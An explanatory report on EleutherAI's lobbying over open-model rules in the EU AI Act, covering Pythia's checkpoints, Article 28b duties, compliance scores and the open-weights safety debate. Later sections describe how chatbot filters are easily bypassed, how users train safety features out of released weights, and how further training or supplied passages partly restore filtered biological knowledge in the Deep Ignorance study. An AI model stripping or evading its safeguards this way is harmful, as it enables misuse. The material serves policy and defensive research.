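# EleutherAI's advocacy for open models in the EU AI Act

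## Who is EleutherAI, and why did it take part in the AI Act debate?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and publishes nearly everything that goes into making them. In 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, EleutherAI and a handful of allied organisations argued that the law should not put the same duties on openly shared research models as on commercial products. Although the US-based group had no product on the European market, anyone in Europe could download its models, and successive drafts of the Act had begun to cover such models.

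### From chat server to research institute

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, but kept the model private. That July, according to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build an equivalent in public. Stella Biderman, who now runs the group, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the founders expected models like GPT-3 to shape the future of the field and thought that withholding them hindered research on their abilities, limits and biases.

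Most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a laboratory with no formal membership, where anyone could join a project channel, read the discussion and start contributing. Nobody received a salary, but cloud companies and other backers donated money and computing time. Phang and colleagues admit that volunteers lost interest or delivered late or not at all, and that rival groups could take ideas from the open channels.

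It nevertheless produced several widely used releases. The first was a dataset, which *The Pile* (2021) describes as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, Wikipedia and computer code. The models GPT-Neo and GPT-J followed in 2021. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. In early 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters that it had trained on 96 graphics processors. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues wrote that they believed it was the largest model of its type whose weights the public could download. It was still much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

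EleutherAI could not keep relying on volunteers. Its *Year Two Preface* explains that few people can hold a full-time job and do serious AI research in the evenings. Leahy and Black left to found a company, Conjecture, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute, funded by donations and grants, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. The coalition's position paper of July 2023 says the group spent "nearly three years" without a legal identity, although July 2020 to early 2023 is closer to two and a half. EleutherAI had been a legal entity, on which a regulator could serve a notice, for only a few months when it began lobbying the European Parliament.

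### What the group releases

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers choose an architecture, which fixes how the weights combine in a calculation, and then training adjusts the weights until the calculation predicts the next piece of text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it with further training at a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

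A model's weights alone reveal little about how it came to behave as it does. With ordinary software, the source code is usually enough to explain and reproduce what a program does. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, EleutherAI's July 2023 position paper, points out that AI also requires the training data, the code that ran the training and the tests that guided the developers' choices. Many companies publish only the weights. A model is usually called open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it, but people in the field disagree about how much of the data and code must also be public. EleutherAI is among the most open developers under any of the competing definitions.

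It also publishes checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, and its main project of 2023, Pythia, consists largely of them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presented 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained one set of eight on the Pile and the other on a copy without near-duplicate texts, using the same text in the same order for every model within a set. It saved each model once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps and then after every thousandth step. This produced 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 in total.

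The many copies let researchers study how a model learns. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether a passage's place in the training order makes this more likely. They knew which text each checkpoint had been trained on, so they could test this, and they found that the position made no difference. In another experiment, they started from earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training after changing most of the gendered pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Neither experiment would have been possible with only the final weights. One of EleutherAI's main complaints about the Parliament's draft concerned whether the law would count Pythia as one research project or as thousands of separate models.

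In the position paper, the coalition calls models of this kind "research artifacts". That description fits how EleutherAI presents its Pythia models. In the model card (the information sheet published with a model) for the largest version, *pythia-12b*, EleutherAI states that the suite is not a product and is unsuitable for direct use with the public. Pythia has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and it lacks the filters and support that come with a commercial chatbot.

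Yet in the same card, EleutherAI permits anyone to adapt and deploy the model, under a licence that allows commercial use, and asks them to carry out their own risk assessment first. The coalition also cites commercial products that incorporate EleutherAI's components as evidence of the group's value. "Research artifact" therefore describes what EleutherAI intends and does, but does not limit what others do afterwards. The label mattered because most duties in EU product law begin when somebody places a product on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A group that uploads weights for scientists can fairly argue that it is not doing this, but the argument is weaker if a company starts using the same weights soon afterwards.

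### Biderman and Skowron

Two people have spoken for EleutherAI on policy. EleutherAI's *Staff* lists Biderman as executive director and Aviya Skowron as head of policy and ethics. Biderman is also a lead author on the GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia papers, and so was defending a kind of work that Biderman does personally. Skowron is a co-author of the Pythia paper. The revision history of EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* (2023) shows that Skowron's account updated the model card in March and June 2023, before and after the April letter to Parliament, but not which sentences they changed. A conference biography, All Things Open's *Aviya Skowdron* (the misspelling is the organisers'), mentions their work on EU and US regulation and an affiliation with an AI ethics laboratory at the Australian National University.

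Existing records only partly show who drafted each text. The April letter and the July position paper carry the names of organisations, not people. Biderman says that EleutherAI and Open Future, a European think tank, were among the organisations that wrote the July paper, and that LAION, a German non-profit, signed it. Biderman also reports co-writing the blog post that EleutherAI published with the paper. Skowron's job makes it likely that they helped with the drafting, but this is not documented.

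### Three drafts of one law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the directly elected Parliament then each adopt a position. After that, negotiators for the three institutions agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The AI Act took more than three years to go through this process, and its treatment of models like EleutherAI's changed at every stage.

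The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). It sorted AI systems by intended use and put most of its duties on high-risk uses. The Commission also wanted to ban some practices outright and require transparency for certain others. The coalition's later summary, that the proposal governed only high-risk systems, is therefore a little too narrow, but it is right on what mattered to EleutherAI. A model in a public repository carried no duties of its own until somebody built it into a regulated system.

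The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added a category of "general purpose AI systems", which can serve many different purposes, and its definition explicitly included open-source software and pre-trained models. The Council left open how heavy the burden would be. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply to such systems directly. A later implementing act, which is a form of secondary legislation, would specify how to adapt them. The Council also exempted AI systems made solely for scientific research, along with research and development activity in general, and the coalition welcomed this part.

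Neither text treated open source as a category deserving its own rules, as Zuzanna Warso observed in Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), but Parliament's did. It exempted free and open-source "AI components" (a term it left undefined) unless a provider marketed them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system or of certain other regulated systems. The exemption did not cover foundation models, which Parliament defined as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B fits that definition well, and a new Article 28b set duties for the makers of all such models. Parliament's text therefore did the most for open-source developers in general but also placed the heaviest demands on EleutherAI.

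Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogue opened the same evening, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to take effect in phases, according to Osborne (2025) in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The final text uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of Parliament's "foundation models" and contains some exemptions for open source.

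### What EleutherAI signed

EleutherAI's documented interventions fall at two moments, one shortly before Parliament fixed its position and one early in the trilogue.

- 14 April 2023: a letter to four members of the European Parliament, among them Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who were steering the Act through the chamber. The date comes from the file name of the published copy, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*. Eight organisations asked Parliament to strike the sentence that excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, ahead of a vote planned for 26 April.
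- 26 July 2023: the position paper, addressed to the trilogue negotiators, with six signatories and five recommendations. GitHub announced it in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*.
- 26 July 2023: a post on EleutherAI's own blog, which sets out what the Parliament's draft would mean for Pythia. In it the group promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish what compliance cost.

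| Organisation | What it is | April letter | July paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Non-profit AI research group | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | Platform for sharing software, owned by Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Company that hosts models and datasets | Yes | Yes |
| LAION | German non-profit that releases image-text datasets and models | Yes | Yes |
| Creative Commons | Non-profit that maintains the Creative Commons licences | Yes | Yes |
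| Open Future | European think tank on openness | Yes | Yes |
| OpenForum Europe | Think tank on open technology | Yes | No |
| Wikimedia | The organisation behind Wikipedia | Yes | No |

The coalition had commercial as well as charitable motives. GitHub and Hugging Face are businesses whose platforms depend on people uploading code and models without fear of the consequences, and the April letter openly states that the exemption would give their users clarity. EleutherAI gave the coalition what neither company could, a real example of a non-profit that trains large models, gives them away and would have had to meet the same requirements as OpenAI or Google. The letter uses the group as its leading example and illustrates it with Pythia's checkpoints.

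EleutherAI also cared about the AI Act because it could influence laws outside the EU. In the July blog post, EleutherAI noted that other countries were looking to the Act as they drafted their own rules, and it hoped an honest account of its compliance costs would be useful to their lawmakers too.

LAION also published two open letters in 2023, which are easy to confuse with the coalition's texts. *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (28 April 2023), backed by a European network of AI researchers and the German AI Association, called for publicly funded supercomputers and lighter rules for open models. *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (21 September 2023) urged the EU to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. That goes further than the coalition's July paper, which accepts some baseline duties for foundation models that developers market or put into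 service. EleutherAI is not among the listed supporters of either letter.

While the trilogue continued that autumn, Biderman and Skowron also wrote for other audiences. With two co-authors, they published a critique of an index that scores AI companies on transparency, dated 26 October 2023 on EleutherAI's blog. At about the same time, Biderman called for public funding of open research in a statement to the Senate forum. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on models with widely available weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI replied that restricting such models would have large drawbacks and comparatively little benefit.

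## What did EleutherAI and its allies object to, and what did they ask for?

In April 2023 the coalition wanted Parliament to delete a sentence that denied open general-purpose models the AI Act's open-source exemption. The draft of 23 March exempted open-source AI components from the Act. In their letter, which Open Future published with the draft wording attached, the eight organisations identified three exceptions: open systems deployed commercially; open systems in high-risk, banned or transparency-regulated uses; and all open general-purpose models, regardless of what their makers did with them. The coalition called much of this scope well reasoned and objected only to the last exception, under which a group that published weights for study and sold nothing would lose the exemption because of the kind of model it made.

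Parliament kept the sentence in substance, but Article 2(5e) of the adopted text withheld the exemption from "foundation models" instead of "fundamental general purpose AI models" (European Parliament, 2024). By then, deleting the sentence would not have been enough to exempt open foundation models, because Article 28b expressly covered models under free and open-source licences. The coalition's July paper therefore addressed the duties as well as the exemption.

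### When would the duties have applied?

Article 28b required providers to comply before making a foundation model available on the market or putting it into service. Putting into service means supplying an AI system in the EU for first use or for one's own use. It was unclear whether uploading weights to a public repository counted as either. Recitals are explanatory passages that introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation. Recital 12b suggested that neither jointly developing open-source AI components nor publishing them in an open repository should count. It listed signs of commercial activity, such as charging for the component or for technical support.

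On that reading, EleutherAI could have uploaded Pythia free of charge without taking on any duties under Article 28b. But the recital concerned "AI components", which Parliament had not defined, and Article 2(5e) excluded foundation models from the exemption for components. Law and Krier (2023), two policy researchers at Google DeepMind, took the narrower view of the duties in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*. They read the draft as covering open models that a provider supplied commercially or put into service, and expected significant liabilities for some of their makers. In its July blog post, EleutherAI assumed that the draft covered Pythia. Its complaints about individual duties apply only if that assumption was right, or if a free release could count as commercial activity.

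### Article 28b, duty by duty

| Provision | Duty | Coalition's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 28b(2a) | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks, using methods such as the involvement of independent experts | Could force developers to hire outside auditors |
| 28b(2b) | Use only datasets under suitable data governance, including checks for bias | None |
| 28b(2c) | Reach appropriate levels of performance, safety, cybersecurity and other qualities, and test for them | None specific |
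| 28b(2d) | Follow energy-saving standards and make consumption measurable | Only the owner of the computing cluster can measure it accurately |
| 28b(2e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for downstream developers | None |
| 28b(2f) | Set up a quality management system | Needs a final product and dedicated staff |
| 28b(2g) | Register the model in an EU database | Thousands of entries for Pythia (April letter) |
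| 28b(3) | Keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years | Nobody to hold it in a group without legal form |
| 28b(4) | For generative AI: transparency, safeguards against illegal output, a summary of copyrighted training data | None |

EleutherAI and its allies considered the requirement for a quality management system the biggest obstacle. In their position paper, they argued that such a system usually presupposes a final product, whose purpose determines the standards, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither. The point about staff is stronger than the one about a final product. Parliament wanted the system to document compliance with Article 28b, which does not require a finished product. Providers could experiment with how they met the requirement, but they would still have needed someone to do the work.

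A more speculative worry was that authorities could interpret (2a) as an order to contract independent experts, at a cost that the risks of many models did not justify. Parliament's wording makes that reading unlikely, because it mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. Parliament also acknowledged in Recital 60h that third-party auditing of foundation models was still under development. The coalition added that outside experts can already examine open models more easily than closed ones.

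On energy, EleutherAI went further and called compliance "currently impossible". It does not own the processors it trains on, and some cloud providers treat data about their clusters as proprietary. The draft was less demanding than the blog post implied. The duty to follow energy-saving standards would not have applied until the EU published them. Parliament also required developers to design models so that their energy use could be measured and logged, but it did not plainly require them to report a cluster's energy use. The registration form covered computing power and training time. A developer using borrowed machines could still have struggled to measure energy use, which is the narrower point the July paper makes.

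Record-keeping was also a problem because many open projects are loose collaborations with no formal organisation. The coalition asked who in such a group would answer for the documents ten years later. An authority needs a person or body to contact, even though open projects already publish their documentation and would have little trouble storing it. EleutherAI had solved this problem for itself by becoming a legal entity a few months earlier, so it was arguing on behalf of informal groups like the one it had been.

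### Would Pythia have counted as thousands of models?

The coalition used Pythia to illustrate the registration duty. In its April letter, it counted the suite's 2,464 checkpoints (16 models × 154) as "nearly 2500 registrations". Each entry would have described the model's data sources, capabilities, limitations, risks, training resources and test results, among other things. In a July post, EleutherAI put the number at over 5,000 "variations and partially trained model checkpoints", each with its own documentation, testing and reporting. It did not show how it calculated this figure. Even doubling 2,464 gives only 4,928, so the count must include models beyond those 16 sets of checkpoints, but EleutherAI did not identify them in the post.

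Both figures are right only if every checkpoint was legally a separate foundation model. Parliament's text contains nothing about checkpoints, versions or families of models. A late Pythia checkpoint arguably meets the definition of a foundation model, because anyone can download it and train it further, just like the finished model. The earliest checkpoints do not meet it, because 16 were saved before training began and another 160 within the first 512 of 143,000 training steps.

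Other parts of Article 28b suggest that each training run counts once. Providers had to deal with risks "prior and throughout development" and maintain suitable performance over a model's lifecycle, which makes sense only if a single model passes through many states. Pythia would then have needed 16 entries, or conceivably one for the whole suite. But EleutherAI published the intermediate states as separate downloads, and a cautious lawyer could not have ruled out a separate entry for each. EleutherAI presented one possible reading of an unclear text as the settled one. It had good reason to want the text clarified, but its claim that it "would not be able to do a project like this again" depends on the least favourable reading at every step.

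### The July recommendations

The coalition took its model from EU rules for ordinary software. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, and a new Product Liability Directive, on compensation for defective ones. Both proposals exempted open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial transaction. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer has to make sure that the product complies. The coalition wanted the AI Act to divide responsibility in the same way, and made five recommendations to the negotiators:

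1. Define "AI component".
2. Make clear that developing open-source components together, or publishing them in a repository, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Keep Parliament's proposed AI Office, an EU body that would coordinate national regulators, and involve open-source developers in its work.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption. Parliament had excluded such testing to prevent a loophole, and the coalition feared that this would rule out the online demonstrations through which outsiders try a new model.
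5. Replace the single set of duties for foundation models with two tiers.

The lower tier would apply to every foundation model that a developer put into service or made available on the market. It consisted of risk assessment (2a), data governance (2b), technical documentation (2e) and the duties for generative AI (4). The remaining duties would apply only to models made available on the market, or to models put into service that exceeded a threshold. The coalition proposed no figure for the threshold, which the AI Office would set and periodically review.

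Under this plan, EleutherAI's duties for Pythia would have depended on what it did with the models. If it only uploaded the weights, it would have had no duties under the second recommendation. If it ran a free public chatbot on one of the models, the lower tier would have applied, and if it sold access, all of Article 28b would have applied. The "baseline" would therefore have covered only models that were deployed or marketed, leaving out most of what EleutherAI does.

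In April, the coalition wanted open general-purpose models exempt unless somebody deployed them commercially or in a regulated use. In July, it accepted some duties for non-commercial models in service, whatever their use, and the full set of duties for such models above the threshold. The change was smaller than the talk of tiers suggests. Under both proposals, uploading a model for free carried no duties. The coalition did not ask in either month for a blanket exemption, which would free every model under an open licence, including those that companies sell.

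In its July plan, the coalition criticised (2a) for its reference to independent experts but kept it in the lower tier without suggesting new wording. Perhaps it trusted the words "such as" after all, but the paper does not explain why. The coalition also moved (2c), which set requirements on safety and cybersecurity, to the upper tier without specifically objecting to it. And it accepted all of paragraph 4, which required makers of models for generative AI to train them with adequate safeguards against illegal output. Pythia has no such safeguards, so this requirement could have been harder for a group like EleutherAI to meet than the ten-year archive.

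### Could developers have complied?

The day after Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which compared industry practice with the draft. They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the text and chose the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. They graded ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of the 12, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored every provider independently before the whole team settled the final marks.

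BLOOM, an open multilingual model from the BigScience project, scored highest with 36 points, followed by EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX with 29, according to The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 points for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* listed Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha at the bottom, with 7 and 5. The scores apply only to June 2023, and developers have long since replaced all these models.

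EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources, but only 10 of 28 for everything else, including evaluation, risk mitigation and deployment. Bommasani and colleagues saw a similar pattern across providers. Open releases did well on disclosure, while restricted ones did well on deployment, where PaLM 2 scored 11 of 12. Developers can hardly monitor who uses a model once its weights are public.

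People drew different lessons from this. The Stanford team suggested stronger deployment requirements for whoever brings a foundation model to market. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that lawmakers should regulate high-risk applications and leave the underlying models alone. It also interpreted the scores as showing that open providers comply better overall, but LLaMA's 21 points do not support that.

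Bommasani and colleagues judged that providers could feasibly comply with the draft. They noted that a developer who matched the better of BLOOM and OpenAI on every requirement would reach 42 points. But no developer had done this, and the team conceded that open release makes some deployment disclosures harder. More importantly, they left out a few of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside, and they warned that the scores therefore understate the difficulty of complying with all 22.

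The grades only partly contradict EleutherAI. The near-perfect mark for data and computing, a category that included energy, casts doubt on the claim that a group without its own cluster could not report such information. But the graders used their own rubric, and a regulator might have wanted figures that the cloud providers keep secret. Quality management and record-keeping depend on a group's internal organisation, so public disclosures are poor evidence of whether it could meet those duties. The test supports the view that EleutherAI could have met most of the disclosure duties, but it does not show that a volunteer group could have met the rest.

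### The case against an exemption

Critics of an exemption objected first that its key terms were undefined. Muller and Rebrean's *AIA Trilogue Topics*, written for the Dutch organisation ALLAI during the trilogue, pointed out that an "AI component" could be source code, a dataset, a model or a training process, and that "open source" had no clear definition either. Without clear definitions, companies could claim open-source status to escape the law. The coalition agreed that a definition was missing, so it put one first among its requests, but it offered no wording.

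Muller and Rebrean also argued that an exemption could hurt open developers. Suppose a company builds a high-risk system with an exempt dataset that represents some groups poorly. The company must still meet the Act's standards, but the dataset's makers had no obligations to it, and fixing the fault may be very costly or impossible. Companies might therefore avoid open components. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere wrote a policy brief out of a similar concern about general-purpose models as a whole. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, they argued that the Act should cover such models throughout their life cycle and not exempt the original developers. One of the brief's leaders, Irene Solaiman, worked at Hugging Face, a member of the coalition.

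The coalition replied that whoever builds the product should be responsible for it, and that successful open projects document their work anyway. The point about documentation is fair for EleutherAI, which documents its work unusually fully. It is less convincing for the hundreds of other open foundation models the coalition counted, since Recital 12c only encouraged their makers to publish model and data cards. Muller and Rebrean were open to some exemptions, but they wanted a strict definition, a review of which duties open developers could meet, and a way to intervene if a component became too risky. The July plan resembles their proposal for a review.

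Dangerous models that nobody sells are a harder problem. Law and Krier thought that developers should be free to release the open models of 2023, and that the draft was too broad. But they expected later models to pose biological or cybersecurity risks, and wanted regulators to prepare safety evaluations and restrict the release of models that proved dangerous. Their employer sold access to closed models and had a commercial interest in the question, though their proposal would not have restricted EleutherAI's existing work. The coalition's threshold only partly addresses their concern. In the July paper's detailed description of the upper tier, a very capable model would fall into it once somebody marketed it or put it into service, so a developer who only uploaded the weights could stay outside it.

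Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, explained why that gap matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, limit how much each user generates and repair faults. Nobody can do this for weights on a stranger's computer, and users can train the safety features away. If a developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the model. Harris, who had worked at Meta, cited an EleutherAI model that somebody had trained to imitate the hate speech of the forum 4chan. People downloaded the result more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face removed it, and it remained available elsewhere.

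To prevent this, Harris wanted duties to apply before release, and proposed registration, independent audits and liability for foreseeable misuse. The coalition wanted duties to begin with deployment or sale, and did not answer the point about recall in its July paper. It argued that openness lets more people find and correct faults, a safety claim that needs separate examination. Both sides accepted thresholds but would have set them very differently. Harris suggested that having more than 10 billion parameters could be enough for a model to count as higher-risk, which would have included GPT-NeoX-20B and the largest Pythia models.

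## Do open weights make AI safer, as EleutherAI argued?

In July 2023, EleutherAI and its allies argued that AI safety depends partly on outsiders being able to examine a model, and that most outsiders can do this only if developers publish its parts. They did not claim that openness alone makes AI safe, and they also wanted regulators to set standards, check that systems suit their purpose and establish who is liable for harm. Biderman made the same case to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum and went further, arguing that closed models are not safe, because companies merely hide their dangers.

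### What outsiders can do with an open model

Developers who report their own test results can make mistakes. Biderman told the forum that the same language model sometimes gets different scores on the same test in different papers. Researchers can settle such discrepancies only if they have the evaluation code, the training data and the details of the set-up. The coalition pointed to cases where people with access to open models had cleared up misunderstandings about published results.

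Its most detailed example concerned bias. Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. The app relied on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset from coalition member LAION. Because the dataset was public, a reporter was able to search it and find specific images that encouraged this behaviour. Researchers later used it to study how its size contributed to the problem. Closed image generators have similar biases, as EleutherAI and its allies noted, but outsiders cannot trace them to their source.

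The Lensa case is good evidence that openness helps people explain a fault. It is weaker evidence that openness makes products safer, because the app was already public and finding the images did not correct the model. Finding them also depended more on the public dataset than on the public weights, since with the weights alone the reporter could have documented the bias but not linked it to particular images.

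Biderman told the Senate that researchers also need training data to study what makes a model more likely to repeat long passages word for word, and whether a model can work out scientific facts that its training text never states. EleutherAI had studied the first question with Pythia's checkpoints. Biderman also complained that even companies still releasing their models were keeping essential training details secret, partly because copyright law was unclear. The research argument therefore supports EleutherAI's kind of release, with data and checkpoints, much more than it supports open weights in general.

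In October 2023, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, including Biderman and Skowron, criticized a Stanford transparency index on EleutherAI's blog. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) argued that the index really measured how well companies document commercial products. They counted only 3 of its 100 points for access to weights and training data, while GPT-4 scored 48% although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it trained the model.

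Biderman most sharply criticized the safety filters on commercial chatbots, calling them "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". Users could easily get around them, and companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. This is a good reason to distrust companies' assurances about safety, but it does not make open models safer, since an open model's filters are even easier to remove.

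Biderman also argued that developers cannot decide in advance which uses are acceptable, because that depends on circumstances only the deployer knows. A hospital and a game studio need different things from a model, and both can choose better if they know its limits and biases. This knowledge helps deployers who want to behave responsibly, but it doesn't stop others from misusing the model.

### The case for withholding some weights

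In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues agreed that open release had mostly done more good than harm so far. They worried that models likely to appear soon could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not release the weights of some of these models, at least initially. Biderman commented on the paper before publication, though this does not imply agreement.

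Like Harris, Seger and colleagues warned that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can remove the safeguards. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it. Users usually want updates to ordinary software because the updates protect them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes abilities, so people who want those abilities have a reason to keep the old copy. Cost isn't much of a barrier to misuse either. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million to train, but only about $4 an hour to run on rented hardware.

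Advocates of open source often reply that openness helps defenders more than attackers. This is often true of ordinary software, because programmers can usually fix a bug completely and send the patch out automatically. Seger and colleagues doubted that it would hold for advanced AI, because developers often don't know what inside a model causes a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative, since the balance varies with the model and its use.

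Seger and colleagues also thought that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness with less risk. A company could offer progressively larger versions through an online service and watch how people used them. It could let vetted researchers download the weights, or pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. They admitted these alternatives have weaknesses. Companies might pick friendly auditors, and when OpenAI tried a reward scheme for ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned little that its own testers had not already found.

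Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, is harder without open weights. Seger and colleagues conceded that it needs full or nearly full access to a model. But they argued that its techniques did not yet work on the largest models of 2023, and that outside researchers sometimes lacked the hardware to run such models.

Pythia was far less capable than the models that worried Seger and colleagues, so none of this is a case against it. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because EleutherAI was defending existing models, while Seger and colleagues were writing about ones that had not been built.

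### How much danger does an open model add?

In February 2024 Biderman and Skowron, with 23 other researchers, including staff of GitHub, Hugging Face and Meta, published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). The paper tried to make the dispute more precise by proposing that open models be judged by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add to what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. For example, a model adds almost no risk if it only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

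They set out six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which Kapoor's group said lacked evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor's group stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show on its own that open models make society less safe. The lack of such evidence also does not show that open models are safe.

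The method does not always support the case for openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and victims had suffered clear harm.

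The low rating for software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

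The baseline also moves with each release, so a long series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then compare each increase with that limit.

### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

EleutherAI later looked for a safeguard that would still work after a model's weights were released. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reported an attempt to stop models from learning dangerous facts. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and Biderman had the original idea.

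Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, for example by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights, and a little further training can make it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, leaving the rest for a small language model to review. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the review and dropped every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main dataset.

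They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of the Pythia models, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. The filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their training data, so the team could attribute any difference in knowledge to the filtering.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Guessing at random among the four options should give 25%, but always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues built stricter versions. In one, the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored close to chance. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, although a leading safeguard applied after training lowered scores slightly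 more. General abilities hardly suffered, and *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog summary, mentions only a slight drop in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's original level. The safeguards applied after training failed much sooner, and additional training on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo them.

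EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes tampering harder, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot. They think the real obstacle for an attacker may be collecting suitable expert text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious weakness now that many AI systems can search the web, although someone who can find a document by searching may not need the model's help. A safeguard added after training reduced the problem, but no combination of defenses the team tried withstood supplied information and further training together.

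In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI writes that effective safeguards become more important as open-weight models approach the abilities of the most capable models of the day. That premise is largely absent from the 2023 texts, in which the coalition presented openness mainly as a way to find faults and wanted whoever built a product to bear most of the responsibility for it. *Deep Ignorance* concerns what a developer should do before releasing any weights, a concern shared by Harris and by Seger and colleagues. EleutherAI's answer was to change the training data and still publish the model, though as a precaution it did not release its dataset of filtered text.

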